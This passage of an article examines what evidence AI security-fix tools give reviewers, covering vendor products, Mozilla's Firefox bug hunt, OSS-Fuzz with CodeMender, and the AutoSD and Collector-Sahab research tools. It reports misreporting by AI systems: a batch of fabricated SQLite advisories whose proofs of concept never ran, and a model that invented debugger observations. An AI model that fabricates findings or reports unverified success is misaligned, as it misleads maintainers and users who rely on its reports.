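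In both companies' workflows, a person makes the final decision. Yan said in the talk that he knew of few companies that fully automate the review of security patches. In the guide, the automated checks are meant to reduce the reviewer's work and leave time for matters the model may have no information about, such as other upcoming changes.

### What Anthropic's own products deliver

Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* says that Claude traces a finding to its root cause, locates other places with the same flaw and writes "a minimal diff with a regression test" for the team to review. The documentation for Claude Security, Anthropic's product for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, describes a different set of deliverables. The product is available as a plugin for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and as a hosted service.

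The plugin delivers a patch file and a note explaining the change. According to Anthropic, a second agent first reads the patch and runs the project's tests "when it can". It must vouch that the patch addresses the finding, introduces no new vulnerability and otherwise leaves behaviour unchanged. If it cannot, the developer gets a short explanation and no patch.

These conditions closely match Li and colleagues' three requirements for a correct security patch. But the second agent checks them by reading the code and perhaps running existing tests. Anthropic doesn't mention replaying the exploit or adding a regression test at this stage, so the reviewer receives a strong judgement but little to rerun. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the plugin's listing, does say that findings include reproduction steps, which a developer could try before and after applying the patch.

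An earlier edition of Anthropic's documentation, *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities*, said the note would state when the patched code had no tests. The current edition omits this. The detail is useful to a reviewer because a patch described only as "reviewed by an independent agent" could have passed 200 tests or never been run.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, each finding in the hosted service includes a description of the problem, guidance on fixing it, an account of how an attack would work and Claude's reasons for believing it. The "Evidence" field contains the files and lines that Claude cites. A reviewer can read these but has nothing to run. To get a fix, the developer opens the finding in Claude Code.

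The hosted service also closes findings differently from Codex Security. Claude checks open findings against code changes, marks them fixed when the fix lands and reopens them if it later finds the problem again. The status therefore depends on code the team has merged, whereas Codex verifies a local copy. However, Anthropic does not describe running an exploit before the status changes. It also acknowledges that two scans of the same code can return different results, so Claude's failure to find a hole again is weaker evidence of a fix than a CodeQL query that no longer matches. Anthropic warns on its product page, *Claude Security*, that Claude can make mistakes and that people should review patches before applying them.

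### What reaches the reviewer

With Xint, another AI security product, the code owner does the final check by rerunning the exploit after installing the fix. This can catch mistakes that a test on a developer's copy cannot, such as a server still running the old version. The owner also does not have to rely on the vendor's report, although the rerun tests only the original attack.

The table compares the products for which OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub describe what the package contains. "Not documented" means the company does not mention the item in its description of the fix workflow, though a particular fix may still include it.

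| Product | Text | Test file | Reproducer | Commands and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub agentic autofix | Summary of the fix and why it closes the alert | Not documented | Not documented | CodeQL result, validation steps and session log |
| OpenAI Codex Security | Finding, remaining proof gap and reasons for any failure to fix | Regression test in the patch | When feasible; not listed among the CI/CD outputs | Verification commands and results |
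| Claude Security plugin | Finding and a note on the patch | Not documented | Reproduction steps with the finding | Command for applying the patch; test results not documented |
| Claude Security hosted service | Finding, account of the attack and guidance on the fix | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

Codex Security has the fullest documented package, but that does not show that its fixes are correct more often. In the documentation discussed here, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how often verified fixes later proved wrong, and GitHub's figures on speed and acceptance do not measure this. To measure it, a vendor would have to sample fixes that passed every check, including those customers had already merged and considered closed, and have people review and attack them again.

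## Firefox and OSS-Fuzz, where open-source maintainers received the evidence

A company that buys a security product chooses which code to scan and can prepare a test environment for it, but open-source maintainers often receive unsolicited reports from strangers. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes maintainers whose inboxes were filling with AI-written reports that lacked specific details. In early 2026, however, engineers at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, received 112 AI-generated reports over two weeks. They had encouraged the senders to submit them in bulk.

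### The reports to Mozilla

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. After twenty minutes, the model found a use-after-free, a fault in which a program keeps using memory after freeing it. An attacker may be able to fill that memory with their own data. One researcher confirmed the bug in a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox release, and two colleagues then confirmed it too. The team filed it in Mozilla's bug tracker with a description and a patch that Claude had written and the team had checked.

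While the researchers were doing this, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the engine. A Mozilla researcher got in touch. After seeing a few more validated bugs, the Mozilla researcher encouraged the team to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one first, even if a crash might have nothing to do with security. By the end, Claude had scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files.

Mozilla's request for bulk submission was unusual because the project had reason to be wary. Its *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* acknowledges that AI-assisted reports had a poor record and that "skepticism is earned". Anthropic's reports were different because they included minimal test cases, inputs cut down to little more than what triggers a bug, so the security team could quickly reproduce each report. This probably also explains the request, since Mozilla's engineers were better placed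 than Anthropic to decide whether a crash mattered. Ben Asher and colleagues concede that an outsider can always miss something about a codebase that makes a finding a false alarm.

According to Ben Asher and colleagues, the Firefox team named minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches as key to trusting the reports. An engineer can run the test cases and proofs of concept to see the bug. Anthropic attached the first patch to help Mozilla work out the root cause. A patch used that way is close to a written explanation, even if nobody merges it, because it points to a place in the code and suggests what is wrong there.

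Mozilla's engineers began landing fixes "within hours", and most of the fixes shipped in Firefox 148 on 24 February. Brian Grinstead, a senior Mozilla engineer, told Axios (*Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026) that the organisation had mobilised several teams, much as it would for a security incident. Mozilla counted 22 security vulnerabilities, 14 of them of high severity, and 90 other bugs. Since these add up to 112, every report seems to have described a real fault, but only about one in five described a security vulnerability. The test cases showed whether something was broken, but Mozilla still had to sort the results by importance, which a smaller project might not have had the staff to do.

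Most of the proofs of concept showed a crash rather than a working attack. Ben Asher and colleagues also asked Claude to turn the reported bugs into exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, succeeded for only two bugs, in a test environment without some of Firefox's usual protections. Testing a fix does not require an exploit if the bug is a misuse of memory, because an input that triggers the bug in the old browser can be replayed in the new one.

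### Mozilla's own pipeline

Mozilla then built its own system, which it described in May 2026 in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Its engineers had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to read high-risk code and point out vulnerabilities, but too many of the findings were false. The new system is a harness, software that directs a model and gives it tools. It runs on top of Mozilla's infrastructure for fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it fail. Mozilla uses the harness to give the model a file, tell it that the file contains a bug, and ask for a test case. The model writes and runs test cases, and the harness discards suspected bugs that it cannot reproduce. Mozilla's staff and software then remove duplicates, judge severity and track each bug until a fix ships.

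One of the Firefox bugs has a very small test case. Firefox limits how many rows a table cell may span, but in HTML a span of zero means that the cell extends to the end of its section. A page that used this setting and then added more than 65,535 rows got past the limit and overflowed a 16-bit field. Fuzzers had missed the bug for years, but an engineer can confirm it by opening the page.

In Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 bugs found with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.6. Mozilla's releases that April fixed 423 security bugs in all, compared with 31 a year earlier by the count in TechCrunch's *How Anthropic's Mythos has rewritten Firefox's approach to cybersecurity*. Grinstead said in an interview quoted in TechRadar's *Mozilla says Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other AI models helped it identify* that the findings that reach the engineers include "almost no false positives".

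Mozilla attributes this change to better models and better techniques for using them, both of which arrived within a few months. The test cases may have helped, since the early attempts had only read the code, but the post gives no results for the new models without test cases or the old models with them. How much the models and the test cases each contributed is therefore unknown. A harness that discards whatever it cannot reproduce will still remove many false findings from any model.

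Mozilla rates severity without building exploits. It normally gives a high rating when AddressSanitizer, a tool that watches a running program for invalid memory access, reports a symptom such as a use-after-free. Its engineers assume somebody could exploit such a bug with enough effort, and they prefer to put their own effort into finding and fixing more bugs. OpenAI prefers a complete working exploit because its purpose is different. A company deciding which of many findings deserve attention wants to know what an attacker can do, whereas Mozilla has already decided to fix the bug.

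Reviewers need a written explanation to interpret some of the test cases. Firefox runs the code of web pages in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, and many of the bugs would help an attacker who already controls that process to escape it. To imitate such an attacker, the model may change Firefox's source code, as long as the changed code runs only inside the sandbox. A reviewer who sees the modified browser fail must check that the changes followed this rule. In another case, a compromised page process could send any image to the privileged main process for decoding. This is dangerous only if the image decoder also has a flaw, so the finding depended on an argument about which data the main process should trust.

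Outsiders usually cannot rerun this evidence at the time of the fix. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed reports private for several months after a fix ships, to protect people who are slow to update, though it made an exception for the dozen bugs in its post. Publishing a regression test that contains the reproducer carries the same risk, because it gives attackers a working input. People deciding how urgently to install the update may therefore be unable to see the evidence that persuaded the maintainer.

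### Who wrote the patches

People wrote the fixes that Firefox shipped. Mozilla patched the first 22 vulnerabilities independently, according to a footnote by Ben Asher and colleagues. Grinstead told TechCrunch that one engineer wrote each patch for the bugs in the May post and another reviewed it. Mozilla asked the model for a patch for every bug, but its engineers usually could not deploy the result directly and used it as a guide to writing their own. "We have not found it to be automatable," Grinstead said. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

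Practice may have changed since then. In November, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) wrote in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla continues to use frontier models "to identify and fix security bugs". That could describe either patches written by a model or the drafts that engineers were already using in May.

In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), a developer who writes as pancake explains what can be wrong with such drafts. Pancake maintains a much smaller project as a hobby, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs called radare2, and received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects. Each finding came with a written report and material for reproducing the bug, and Anthropic also supplied crash logs and proposed patches. Pancake could test every report and spotted no false positives. The patches were less reliable, and often fixed a symptom but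 not its cause, overlooked important design decisions, or left similar bugs in nearby code.

Replaying a reproducer exposes none of these three faults. If a parser miscounts its elements and later writes past the end of an array, adding a check just before the write stops the crash but doesn't correct the count. Pancake also writes that "A reproducer proves that something is wrong", but that choosing the fix requires knowing how the code should work. Anthropic's researchers are cautious even about patches that pass both a replay and the existing tests, and recommend that maintainers review them as they would any outside contribution.

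Unlike Mozilla's engineers, pancake used coding agents to write fixes, and closed about 200 of the reports in four days, with a good deal of manual review. The reproducers also helped to find more bugs, because one of pancake's standard prompts asks an agent to work out the general pattern of a bug from its patch and reproducer, then search for that pattern elsewhere. Used this way, even a reproducer that exercises a single line of code can help to find neighbouring bugs that the patch missed. Following up one report could turn up four more bugs, and the 372 reports grew to roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would require a redesign.

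### Bad reports to curl and false advisories about SQLite

Mozilla notes that asking a model to find a "problem" in some code takes little effort, but answering the resulting report takes a lot of time and work. That work became too much for the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. In January, curl (2026) announced that it would end its bug bounty, which had paid for vulnerability reports since April 2019, to try to reduce what the announcement called "terror reporting". Payments stopped at the end of the month. The project also moved its security reports from HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, to GitHub. The move turned out to be a mistake, and curl (2026) returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

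Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to coverage excerpted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, so the complaint was not about AI as such. Ending the payments gives people less reason to send guesses, but it does not help maintainers tell good reports from bad ones, whereas Mozilla's test cases did. The two projects' experiences are not a fair comparison of reports with and without test cases, because Mozilla was dealing with one well-funded team that checked its first reports by hand, while curl had offered money to anyone.

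In late July 2026, a new GitHub account published a batch of advisories, most of them about the database SQLite. They had entries in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The US government's National Vulnerability Database rated several critical. Afek Berger of the security company JFrog examined six and reports in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (2026) that all six were false.

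One advisory listed a use-after-free in `expr.c` as fixed in SQLite 3.51.3. Berger compared that version with the one before it and found no change to the file, so the fix had never existed. Anyone who relied on the advisory could have upgraded and recorded the vulnerability as closed, and would have been wrong about both the vulnerability and the fix.

Each of the six advisories included a proof of concept. Berger compiled official SQLite releases with AddressSanitizer and ran each proof of concept on them exactly as printed. Three ran as ordinary queries without a fault. The other three contained invalid SQL or malformed data, so SQLite rejected them before reaching the supposedly vulnerable code. A proof of concept that nobody has run is no better evidence than a written description, and it may be more misleading, because readers are likely to assume that somebody tried it.

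An exploit that fails even on the unpatched code is dangerous for automated repair, because a system that runs it only after the fix will record a success whatever the patch does. Berger warns that an agent given an advisory about code that does not exist may produce a patch for that code.

Reading the source code was enough to refute some of the claims. One advisory cited line 3,555 of a file that has 2,706 lines, and two others attributed flaws to functions that did not yet exist in the SQLite version concerned. Such precise details made the advisories look credible but also made them easy to disprove. Berger's other clues are weaker. An AI-text detector flagged the writing, but a true report can also be AI-written. Berger also notes that SQLite's own vulnerability page did not list the entries, but SQLite's developers say they do not track CVEs.

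JFrog's wider audit of 55 advisories from the same account found that 54 were fabricated and one described a real bug. Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE, which runs the catalogue, seemed to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published. Berger blames the process that accepted the advisories, because no step requires anyone to reproduce a bug.

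### A crash as the starting point

Google's OSS-Fuzz avoids invented bugs by starting from a failure that has already happened. Since 2016 this free service has fuzzed open-source projects and reported tens of thousands of bugs, each with an input that made the program fail. In July 2026, Google connected it to CodeMender, a repair agent from Google DeepMind, so that maintainers can receive a patch along with the report. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, describe the sequence:

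1. A fuzzer finds an input that crashes the program.
2. The service passes the details of the crash and the relevant source code to CodeMender.
3. CodeMender explores several possible causes in parallel and writes a patch.
4. The service tests the patch in an isolated environment. It must compile, stop the crash and pass the functionality tests.
5. A Google engineer reviews it.
6. The service attaches the patch to the private vulnerability report.

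Because the crash is already established, step 4 completes the basic check. Step 5, a review, is a temporary measure for the beta phase. Until Google drops it, maintainers will learn little from using the service about how good the patches are without that review.

Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many projects have received AI-generated patches that took more effort to review than they were worth. The service therefore sends nothing to projects whose rules restrict AI-written code. Other eligible projects get patches by default and can opt out.

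For now, the service covers only memory-safety bugs in C and C++, which suit it well because a tool such as AddressSanitizer turns the fault into a visible failure. With the injection in `get_order`, the handler returns three rows instead of one and the program continues normally. Software can detect this only if somebody first writes down which rows the caller is entitled to see. Executable evidence is still possible for such bugs, and pancake's 372 reports included command injection and authentication bypasses with reproducers. But a reproducer for such a bug has to include a statement of what should have happened, which isn't needed when a C program crashes.

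A crash may also point to the wrong place. In an example from *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025), the crash report showed a heap buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory, but the actual mistake was in how the program kept track of nested XML elements while parsing. CodeMender found it with a debugger and a code search tool. A patch at the site of the overflow could have passed all three tests in step 4 by stopping the crash without removing its cause, which is a common way for a fix to be wrong.

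### How CodeMender checks that behaviour is unchanged

The functionality tests in step 4 cover only what the project's developers thought to test. Popa and Flynn list further tools that CodeMender can use to analyse code and validate changes, including fuzzing, differential testing (running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing the results), and SMT solvers (programs that determine whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions). CodeMender also uses language models to review its changes. One highlights differences between the old and new code to look for regressions, and in one of the published examples another checks whether a modified function is functionally equivalent to the original.

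Equivalence here means that P′(x) = P(x) for every input x that does not trigger the fault. The methods support that claim in different ways:

| Method | What it examines | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality tests | Inputs the developers chose | A failing test |
| Differential testing | Any inputs, including generated ones | An input on which the versions differ |
| SMT solver | All inputs, for code small enough to express in logic | A differing input, or a proof that there is none |
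| Language model as judge | The text of both versions | An opinion |

Differential testing would expose the flaw in the quote-deleting fix to `get_order` if its generator happened to produce `'' OR 1=1 --`, without anyone having thought of the attack. But some of the differences it flags are improvements, such as parameter binding finding the order `O'Neil-1`, so somebody has to decide which behaviour the project wants.

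A language model may help with that decision, since it can read comments, documentation and surrounding code for signs of what the developers intended, but it has not run the code. A maintainer who doubts a differential test can rerun the input and compare the two outputs, whereas asking the model again only produces another opinion, which may repeat the same mistake. CodeMender also revises its patch when the judge reports a problem. This makes the judge's final approval weaker evidence, for the same reason that a clean scan is weaker evidence when GitHub's agent has been working towards one.

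Google's commercial version of CodeMender has been in preview since 21 July. According to *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026), the agent proves that a vulnerability is real before fixing it by building an exploit and running it in a sandbox that the customer controls. OpenAI's Codex Security does much the same where it can. To ensure that the fix does not disrupt existing functions, CodeMender relies on a language model's judgement rather than on execution. The developer then reviews the change as a code diff. The reviewer's own knowledge is therefore most valuable for checking existing functions, because a patch that is too strict could break something that no exploit would touch.

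When Google introduced CodeMender in October 2025, the tool had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months. Google's researchers reviewed every fix before it was submitted. Maintainers' acceptance is a better sign that a fix is good than a passing test, because maintainers know the code. But Popa and Flynn do not say how many patches the researchers or maintainers rejected, so a success rate cannot be calculated.

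### From confirmed bugs to merged fixes

Much of the evidence on these programmes comes from the organisations that run them, and Anthropic and Google sell the tools. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) at least includes figures unfavourable to its programme. By 2 November, outside security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings, reproducing each issue, and confirmed 94.2% as real. Over the same period, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities, many without that outside check, to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of these vulnerabilities and, to Anthropic's knowledge, patched 629, or about one in eight of those disclosed.

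Some of the disclosures were only days old, and maintainers sometimes fix a bug without announcing it, so the true share is probably higher. Anthropic gave another reason for the low share in a May statement quoted by SecurityWeek, saying that its reports were adding to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem". Its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, is to supply human-reviewed reports with suggested fixes where it can, and to pace them to what maintainers can handle. Reproducers make bugs quicker to confirm, but Mozilla still needed more than 100 people to write, review, test and release its fixes, and most projects on the dashboard have far less capacity.

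None of the published figures show what happens to a fix after it ships. Google's Chrome team reported in July that language models now generate candidate fixes for most of its vulnerabilities, and that two Chrome releases fixed 1,072 security bugs. AppSec Santa, a security newsletter, noted that the announcement didn't include how many fixes had failed or had to be reversed by developers. The newsletter had looked for a failure or reversal rate for AI-generated security fixes from any vendor or researcher, found none, and asked readers to send one in.

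## AutoSD and Collector-Sahab, explanations built from running the program

A test or an exploit replay ends in a single result, such as a pass or a crash, from which a reviewer learns little about what happened inside the program. Developers usually find that out with a debugger, which pauses a running program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, and displays the values of its variables. Two research tools, built before coding agents were common, attach this kind of information to a fix. AutoSD has a language model run debugger commands and uses the log of what the model tried as the written explanation. Collector-Sahab runs the old and new versions of a program and prints, next to the changed code, values that differ between them.

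### A debugging log as the explanation

Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023) introduced AutoSD, short for Automated Scientific Debugging, in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*. Most repair tools at the time generated many candidate changes and kept those that passed the tests, so a record of that process would not have helped a reviewer much. Kang and colleagues wanted a tool that debugs roughly as people do, so that a reviewer could follow its record. They took the method from Andreas Zeller, a computer scientist who advised programmers to log their hypotheses and experiments.

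AutoSD starts with the faulty function, a test that fails because of the bug, the error message and any bug report. It goes through the following steps up to three times:

1. The model writes a hypothesis about what is wrong or how to fix it.
2. It predicts what it would see if the hypothesis were true.
3. It writes an experiment, either a debugger command that prints a value or an edit to the code followed by a run of the failing test.
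4. AutoSD runs the experiment and gives the model the actual result.
5. The model concludes that the result supports or rejects the hypothesis, or leaves it undecided. It can also declare the debugging finished.

The model writes the patch only after this. Before it does, AutoSD removes rejected hypotheses from the prompt because this improved the repairs, but the developer can still read them in the log.

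One published run concerns a Java bug from Defects4J, a widely used collection of real faults. The model hypothesised that the failure happened when the current token, the piece of input the program was processing, was `END_OBJECT`. It wrote an experiment to check this, and the debugger confirmed it. In the second attempt, the model looked for a change in behaviour that would make the failing test pass. It then combined the two findings in a patch that passed the whole test suite and, within the patched method, was identical to the developers' own.

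The same procedure can also produce an accurate log for a wrong fix. Suppose AutoSD received the original `get_order` and the regression test that sends `' OR 1=1 --`. Its log might read:

| Step | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis (model) | A quotation mark in `order_id` ends the string early | Deleting the quotation mark will fix this |
| Prediction (model) | `OR 1=1` will be outside the quotes | The failing test will pass |
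| Experiment (model) | `b 3 ;; c ;; p sql` | `ADD(2, "order_id = order_id.replace(\"'\", \"\", 1)") AND RUN` |
| Observation (execution) | `"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '' OR 1=1 --'"` | `[No exception triggered]` |
| Conclusion (model) | Supported | Supported, debugging finished |

The first experiment pauses at the function's third line and prints the SQL text. The second inserts the quote-deleting line and reruns the test. Both observations are true, and the first hypothesis explains the bug well. But the final conclusion, which rests on a single passing test, is mistaken. AutoSD's prompt makes this mistake more likely because it tells the model to declare debugging finished once a test has passed.

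### What real execution contributes

Producing the log did not make the repairs much worse. In the expanded journal version of the paper, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare AutoSD, which uses an early version of ChatGPT, with the same model writing patches directly. Each could offer ten patches per bug.

| Bugs | Correctly fixed by AutoSD | Correctly fixed by the model alone |
|---|---|---|
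| 200 small Python programs with an artificial fault | 187 | 177 |
| Defects4J, version 1.2 | 76 | 87 |
| Defects4J, version 2.0 | 113 | 110 |

The shortfall on version 1.2 came almost entirely from one project, a JavaScript compiler, whose variables hold large nested structures. The debugger returned the right values, but the model seems to have had trouble judging whether they supported its hypotheses. AutoSD also took over nine minutes to produce ten patches, while the model alone took two.

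In another experiment on the small Python programs, the researchers disconnected the debugger and let the model invent the observations. The share of runs that gave a plausible patch fell from 73% to 63%. The model's declaration that it had finished also became misleading. Runs that included it were 12.4 percentage points more likely to give a plausible patch when the observations were real, but 11 points less likely when they were invented.

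A reviewer could not easily tell a real debugger log from an invented one, because a model can write convincing debugger output as easily as a convincing reason. The log is therefore executable evidence only if the commands really ran, which a reviewer can check by rerunning one. Even with a real debugger, AutoSD's declaration that debugging is finished is a weak sign that the fix is correct. Among bugs with a plausible patch, AutoSD had correctly fixed 89% when it declared debugging finished and 82% when it did not.

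### Twenty people judge twelve patches

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the logs helped people review patches. They recruited 14 students and six professional developers, and chose 12 Python bugs, six from the small programs and six from BugsInPy, a collection of faults in real projects. For each bug, AutoSD had written a patch that made the failing test pass, but four of the 12 patches were wrong.

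Each participant reviewed six patches, two of them wrong, and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked if each was correct. Participants always saw the faulty code, the failing test and the patch. For three patches chosen at random, they also saw AutoSD's log.

| Bug | Accuracy with the log | Details |
|---|---|---|
| BIP002 (real) | Rose | Wrong patch; 16% found the log helpful |
| BIP003 (real) | Fell | Correct patch; the log made people more cautious |
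| BIP004 (real) | Rose | Wrong patch |
| BIP006 (real) | Rose | Correct patch; 75% found the log helpful |
| Two other real bugs | Rose | Correct patches |
| ARHE105 (small program) | Fell | Some people accepted the log with little scrutiny |
| Five other small programs | Rose on two, unchanged on three | One artificial fault in each |

Accuracy rose on five of the six real bugs. Review times were similar with and without the log, and the difference was not statistically significant for any bug.

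The log for BIP006 helped in the way its designers intended. The patch added a call to `.lower()`, which converts text to lower case. This change can look arbitrary on its own, but the log included an experiment that found the header value `Chunked`, with a capital letter, in the running program. One student said the explanation had shown which part of the code to look at.

For BIP002, people who read the log judged the patch more accurately than those who did not, and Kang and colleagues suggest that they saw how weak its basis was. The model hypothesized that the program appended items in the wrong order and set a breakpoint to check, but the test never reached that line. Instead of trying another line, the model began to suggest that the test was wrong. The final patch had little connection to anything in the log. A short, confident summary would have hidden the failed experiments, which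 is a good reason to keep rejected hypotheses in an explanation, even though they make it longer.

The two falls in accuracy would have different consequences in a real project. The patch for BIP003 was correct, but people who saw the log said they needed more information before accepting it, which would delay a good fix. With ARHE105, people who answered wrongly had trusted the model's reasoning, a mistake that can put a bad fix into the program.

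### How much the study can support

Ten people reviewed each patch, about half of them with the log, so one changed answer could move a bug's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The helpfulness percentages have the same weakness, since 75% and 16% would fit three out of four people and one out of six. The results for single bugs are best read as anecdotes about how people used the logs.

The overall pattern is only slightly stronger evidence. If the log had no effect and accuracy was equally likely to rise or fall on each real bug, accuracy would still rise on at least five of the six about 11% of the time. The journal version adds a statistical test of the effect on accuracy, with a p-value below 0.05. But each participant judged six patches, and a test that treated those judgements as independent would overstate the certainty.

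The study also does not isolate the benefit of execution, because its control group had no explanation. An ordinary paragraph by the same model might have helped as much as the log. The experiment with invented observations shows that execution improved the patches, but reviewers did not see the logs from that experiment.

Seventy percent of participants considered explanations important when using a repair tool, and 55% were satisfied with this form of explanation, including only one of the six professionals. The professionals found the logs too wordy and wanted them connected to "business logic" or specifications. They argued that without that connection, they would have to verify each explanation rigorously and would still gain little from it.

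Eighty percent of participants said that seeing actual values from the program's execution increased their trust. That trust is justified for the values, but readers may extend it to the conclusions printed below them.

### Values that occur in only one version

*Augmenting Diffs With Runtime Information* (Etemadi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) describes Collector-Sahab, a Java tool that adds a before-and-after trace to a diff, the display of removed and added lines that reviewers already use. It shows the trace without stating conclusions. The tool takes the old version, the new version and a test that runs the changed code.

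The hard part is choosing what to show, because even a short test can produce a huge number of values. Collector-Sahab first finds the lines that the patch left unchanged in the method it edited, and sets a breakpoint at each. It then runs the test on both versions and records the variables that each of these lines uses, including the contents of objects down to a set depth. Each record consists of a line, a variable and a value. Write V(P) for the set of records from the old program and V(P′) for the set from the new one, with corresponding lines matched up. The tool computes two differences:

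> V(P) \ V(P′) and V(P′) \ V(P).

Collector-Sahab displays the first record that occurs only in the old version and the first that occurs only in the new one. In one example, a patch to a Java mathematics library changes how the program calculates a variable called `j`. Beside the change, the reviewer sees that `j=27` occurs only in the original version and `j=24` only in the patched one, along with the name of the test.

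The algorithm would work in much the same way on the quote-deleting fix to `get_order`, if the tool supported Python. The fix inserts one line and leaves the others unchanged. With `' OR 1=1 --` as the test input, the main differences are:

| Unchanged line | Variable | Old version | Patched version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sql = f"SELECT ..."` | `order_id` | `' OR 1=1 --` | ` OR 1=1 --` |
| `cursor.execute(sql)` | `sql` | `... id = '' OR 1=1 --'` | `... id = ' OR 1=1 --'` |

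The tool would print only the first row. Reading the same correct values, one reviewer might see that the quotation mark is gone and conclude that the fix works, while another might notice that the rest of the attack still reaches the line that builds the query.

Parameter binding would produce a less revealing trace. That fix edits both lines in the table, so only the statement that returns the rows is left to compare. The trace would show that the attack no longer returns orders, which the reviewer already knows from the exploit replay.

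### How often there is something to show

Etemadi and colleagues ran Collector-Sahab on 584 patches that 15 repair tools had written for Defects4J bugs. With the best setting, it found a difference to display for 555 of them, or 95%, compared with 377 for an earlier tool, didiffff. Of the other 29 patches, Collector-Sahab found no difference for 18 and ran out of memory or time on 11. The 95% measures how often the tool found a difference to display, whether or not the patch was correct.

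Collector-Sahab found relevant differences less often in ordinary changes. The researchers took 50 recent commits by human developers from ten open-source Java projects, and the tool ran successfully on 48. It found no difference in 18 of these. In another 13, the only differences were in values that would have varied anyway, such as file paths or random numbers. The tool can filter these out by ignoring file paths and running each version three times. The remaining 17 commits had a difference caused by the change. Some of the others may have had no effect on behaviour, but often the test did not exercise the effect.

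Even these 50 commits were a favourable selection, because 56 of the 212 that the researchers first collected met every other requirement but had no test that ran the changed code. A before-and-after trace is therefore most practical for bug fixes that come with a reproducer, which can serve as the test.

The method can also miss a change completely. If a patch makes a loop print 100 down to 1 instead of 1 up to 100, the sets of values are identical and both differences are empty. An empty trace therefore does not prove that behaviour is unchanged. This matters because reviewers of a bug fix also need to check that unrelated behaviour has not changed, as Kanda, Shimari and Inoue point out in *didiffff*.

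Four people from industry and four students each rated Collector-Sahab's display and didiffff on several commits, on a scale from 1 to 5. The industry participants gave Collector-Sahab a median of 3.3 for usefulness, about a point more than didiffff, and all four preferred it. They liked that it was concise and appeared within GitHub, whereas didiffff lists every value of every variable. The students gave it 2.3, a point less than didiffff, and split evenly on which they preferred. For two commits, the students wanted to see the variable's type.

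No one in the study had to decide whether a change was correct, so the study provides no evidence that the display improves review. Ratings are a poor substitute for testing this. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model rewrote Python's error messages. Participants found the new messages more readable and less demanding, but there was no statistically significant improvement in how often or how quickly they fixed the bugs.

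### Whose interpretation the reviewer gets

Both tools show the reviewer real values, but they select and interpret them differently. In AutoSD, the model chooses where to look and interprets the result. This saves the reviewer a search, but the log omits whatever the model did not investigate. For example, no experiment in the `get_order` log tries a second quotation mark. Collector-Sahab selects values by a fixed rule, so no model can steer the reviewer towards values that favour the patch. However, the rule does not account for importance, so the first difference may be trivial.

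A reviewer reading an AutoSD log mainly has to check whether each conclusion follows from its observation. In the second attempt on `get_order`, it does not. Collector-Sahab gives no conclusion to check, and the reviewer must already know what the value should be. The difference between `j=27` and `j=24` does not help a reviewer who doesn't know how the program uses `j`.

AutoSD's log is mainly about the bug, because most of its experiments examine the faulty program and the model writes the final patch after they end. Collector-Sahab runs the finished patch but does not identify the cause of the fault. The two could complement each other, with a log explaining the bug and a trace showing how the patch affected the same values.

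Neither tool would help much without an input that triggers the bug. AutoSD needs a failing test for its experiments, and Collector-Sahab needs a test on which the two versions of the program behave differently. If that input covers only one form of an attack, the values in the log or trace will cover only that form too.

### Later work on execution-based explanations

*Show Me Why It's Correct* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents iFix, the closest successor to Collector-Sahab's format. Older repair tools often produced dozens of plausible patches for one bug. iFix groups similar patches, picks up to five representatives, and shows a table of values from the faulty code and each selected patch. The table follows a faulty value from the line that produced it back through the calling methods to the failed test.

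Their main example is a Java function that calculates a statistical test on two samples of 1,500 numbers. It multiplies the sample sizes, then multiplies the result by 3,001. This gives about 6.75 billion, but a Java `int` can hold only about 2.1 billion, so the number wraps round and becomes negative. The function then takes a square root and gets NaN, Java's marker for an invalid numerical result. A repair tool found 33 patches that passed the tests. The values for two of them work out as follows:

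| | Faulty code | Correct patch | A wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed line | `int n1n2prod = n1*n2` | `double n1n2prod = n1*n2` | `int n1n2prod = n1*2*2` |
| `n1n2prod` | 2,250,000 | 2,250,000 | 6,000 |
| `VarU` | about −153 million | about 563 million | about 1.5 million |
| Square root of `VarU` | NaN | about 23,700 | about 1,220 |

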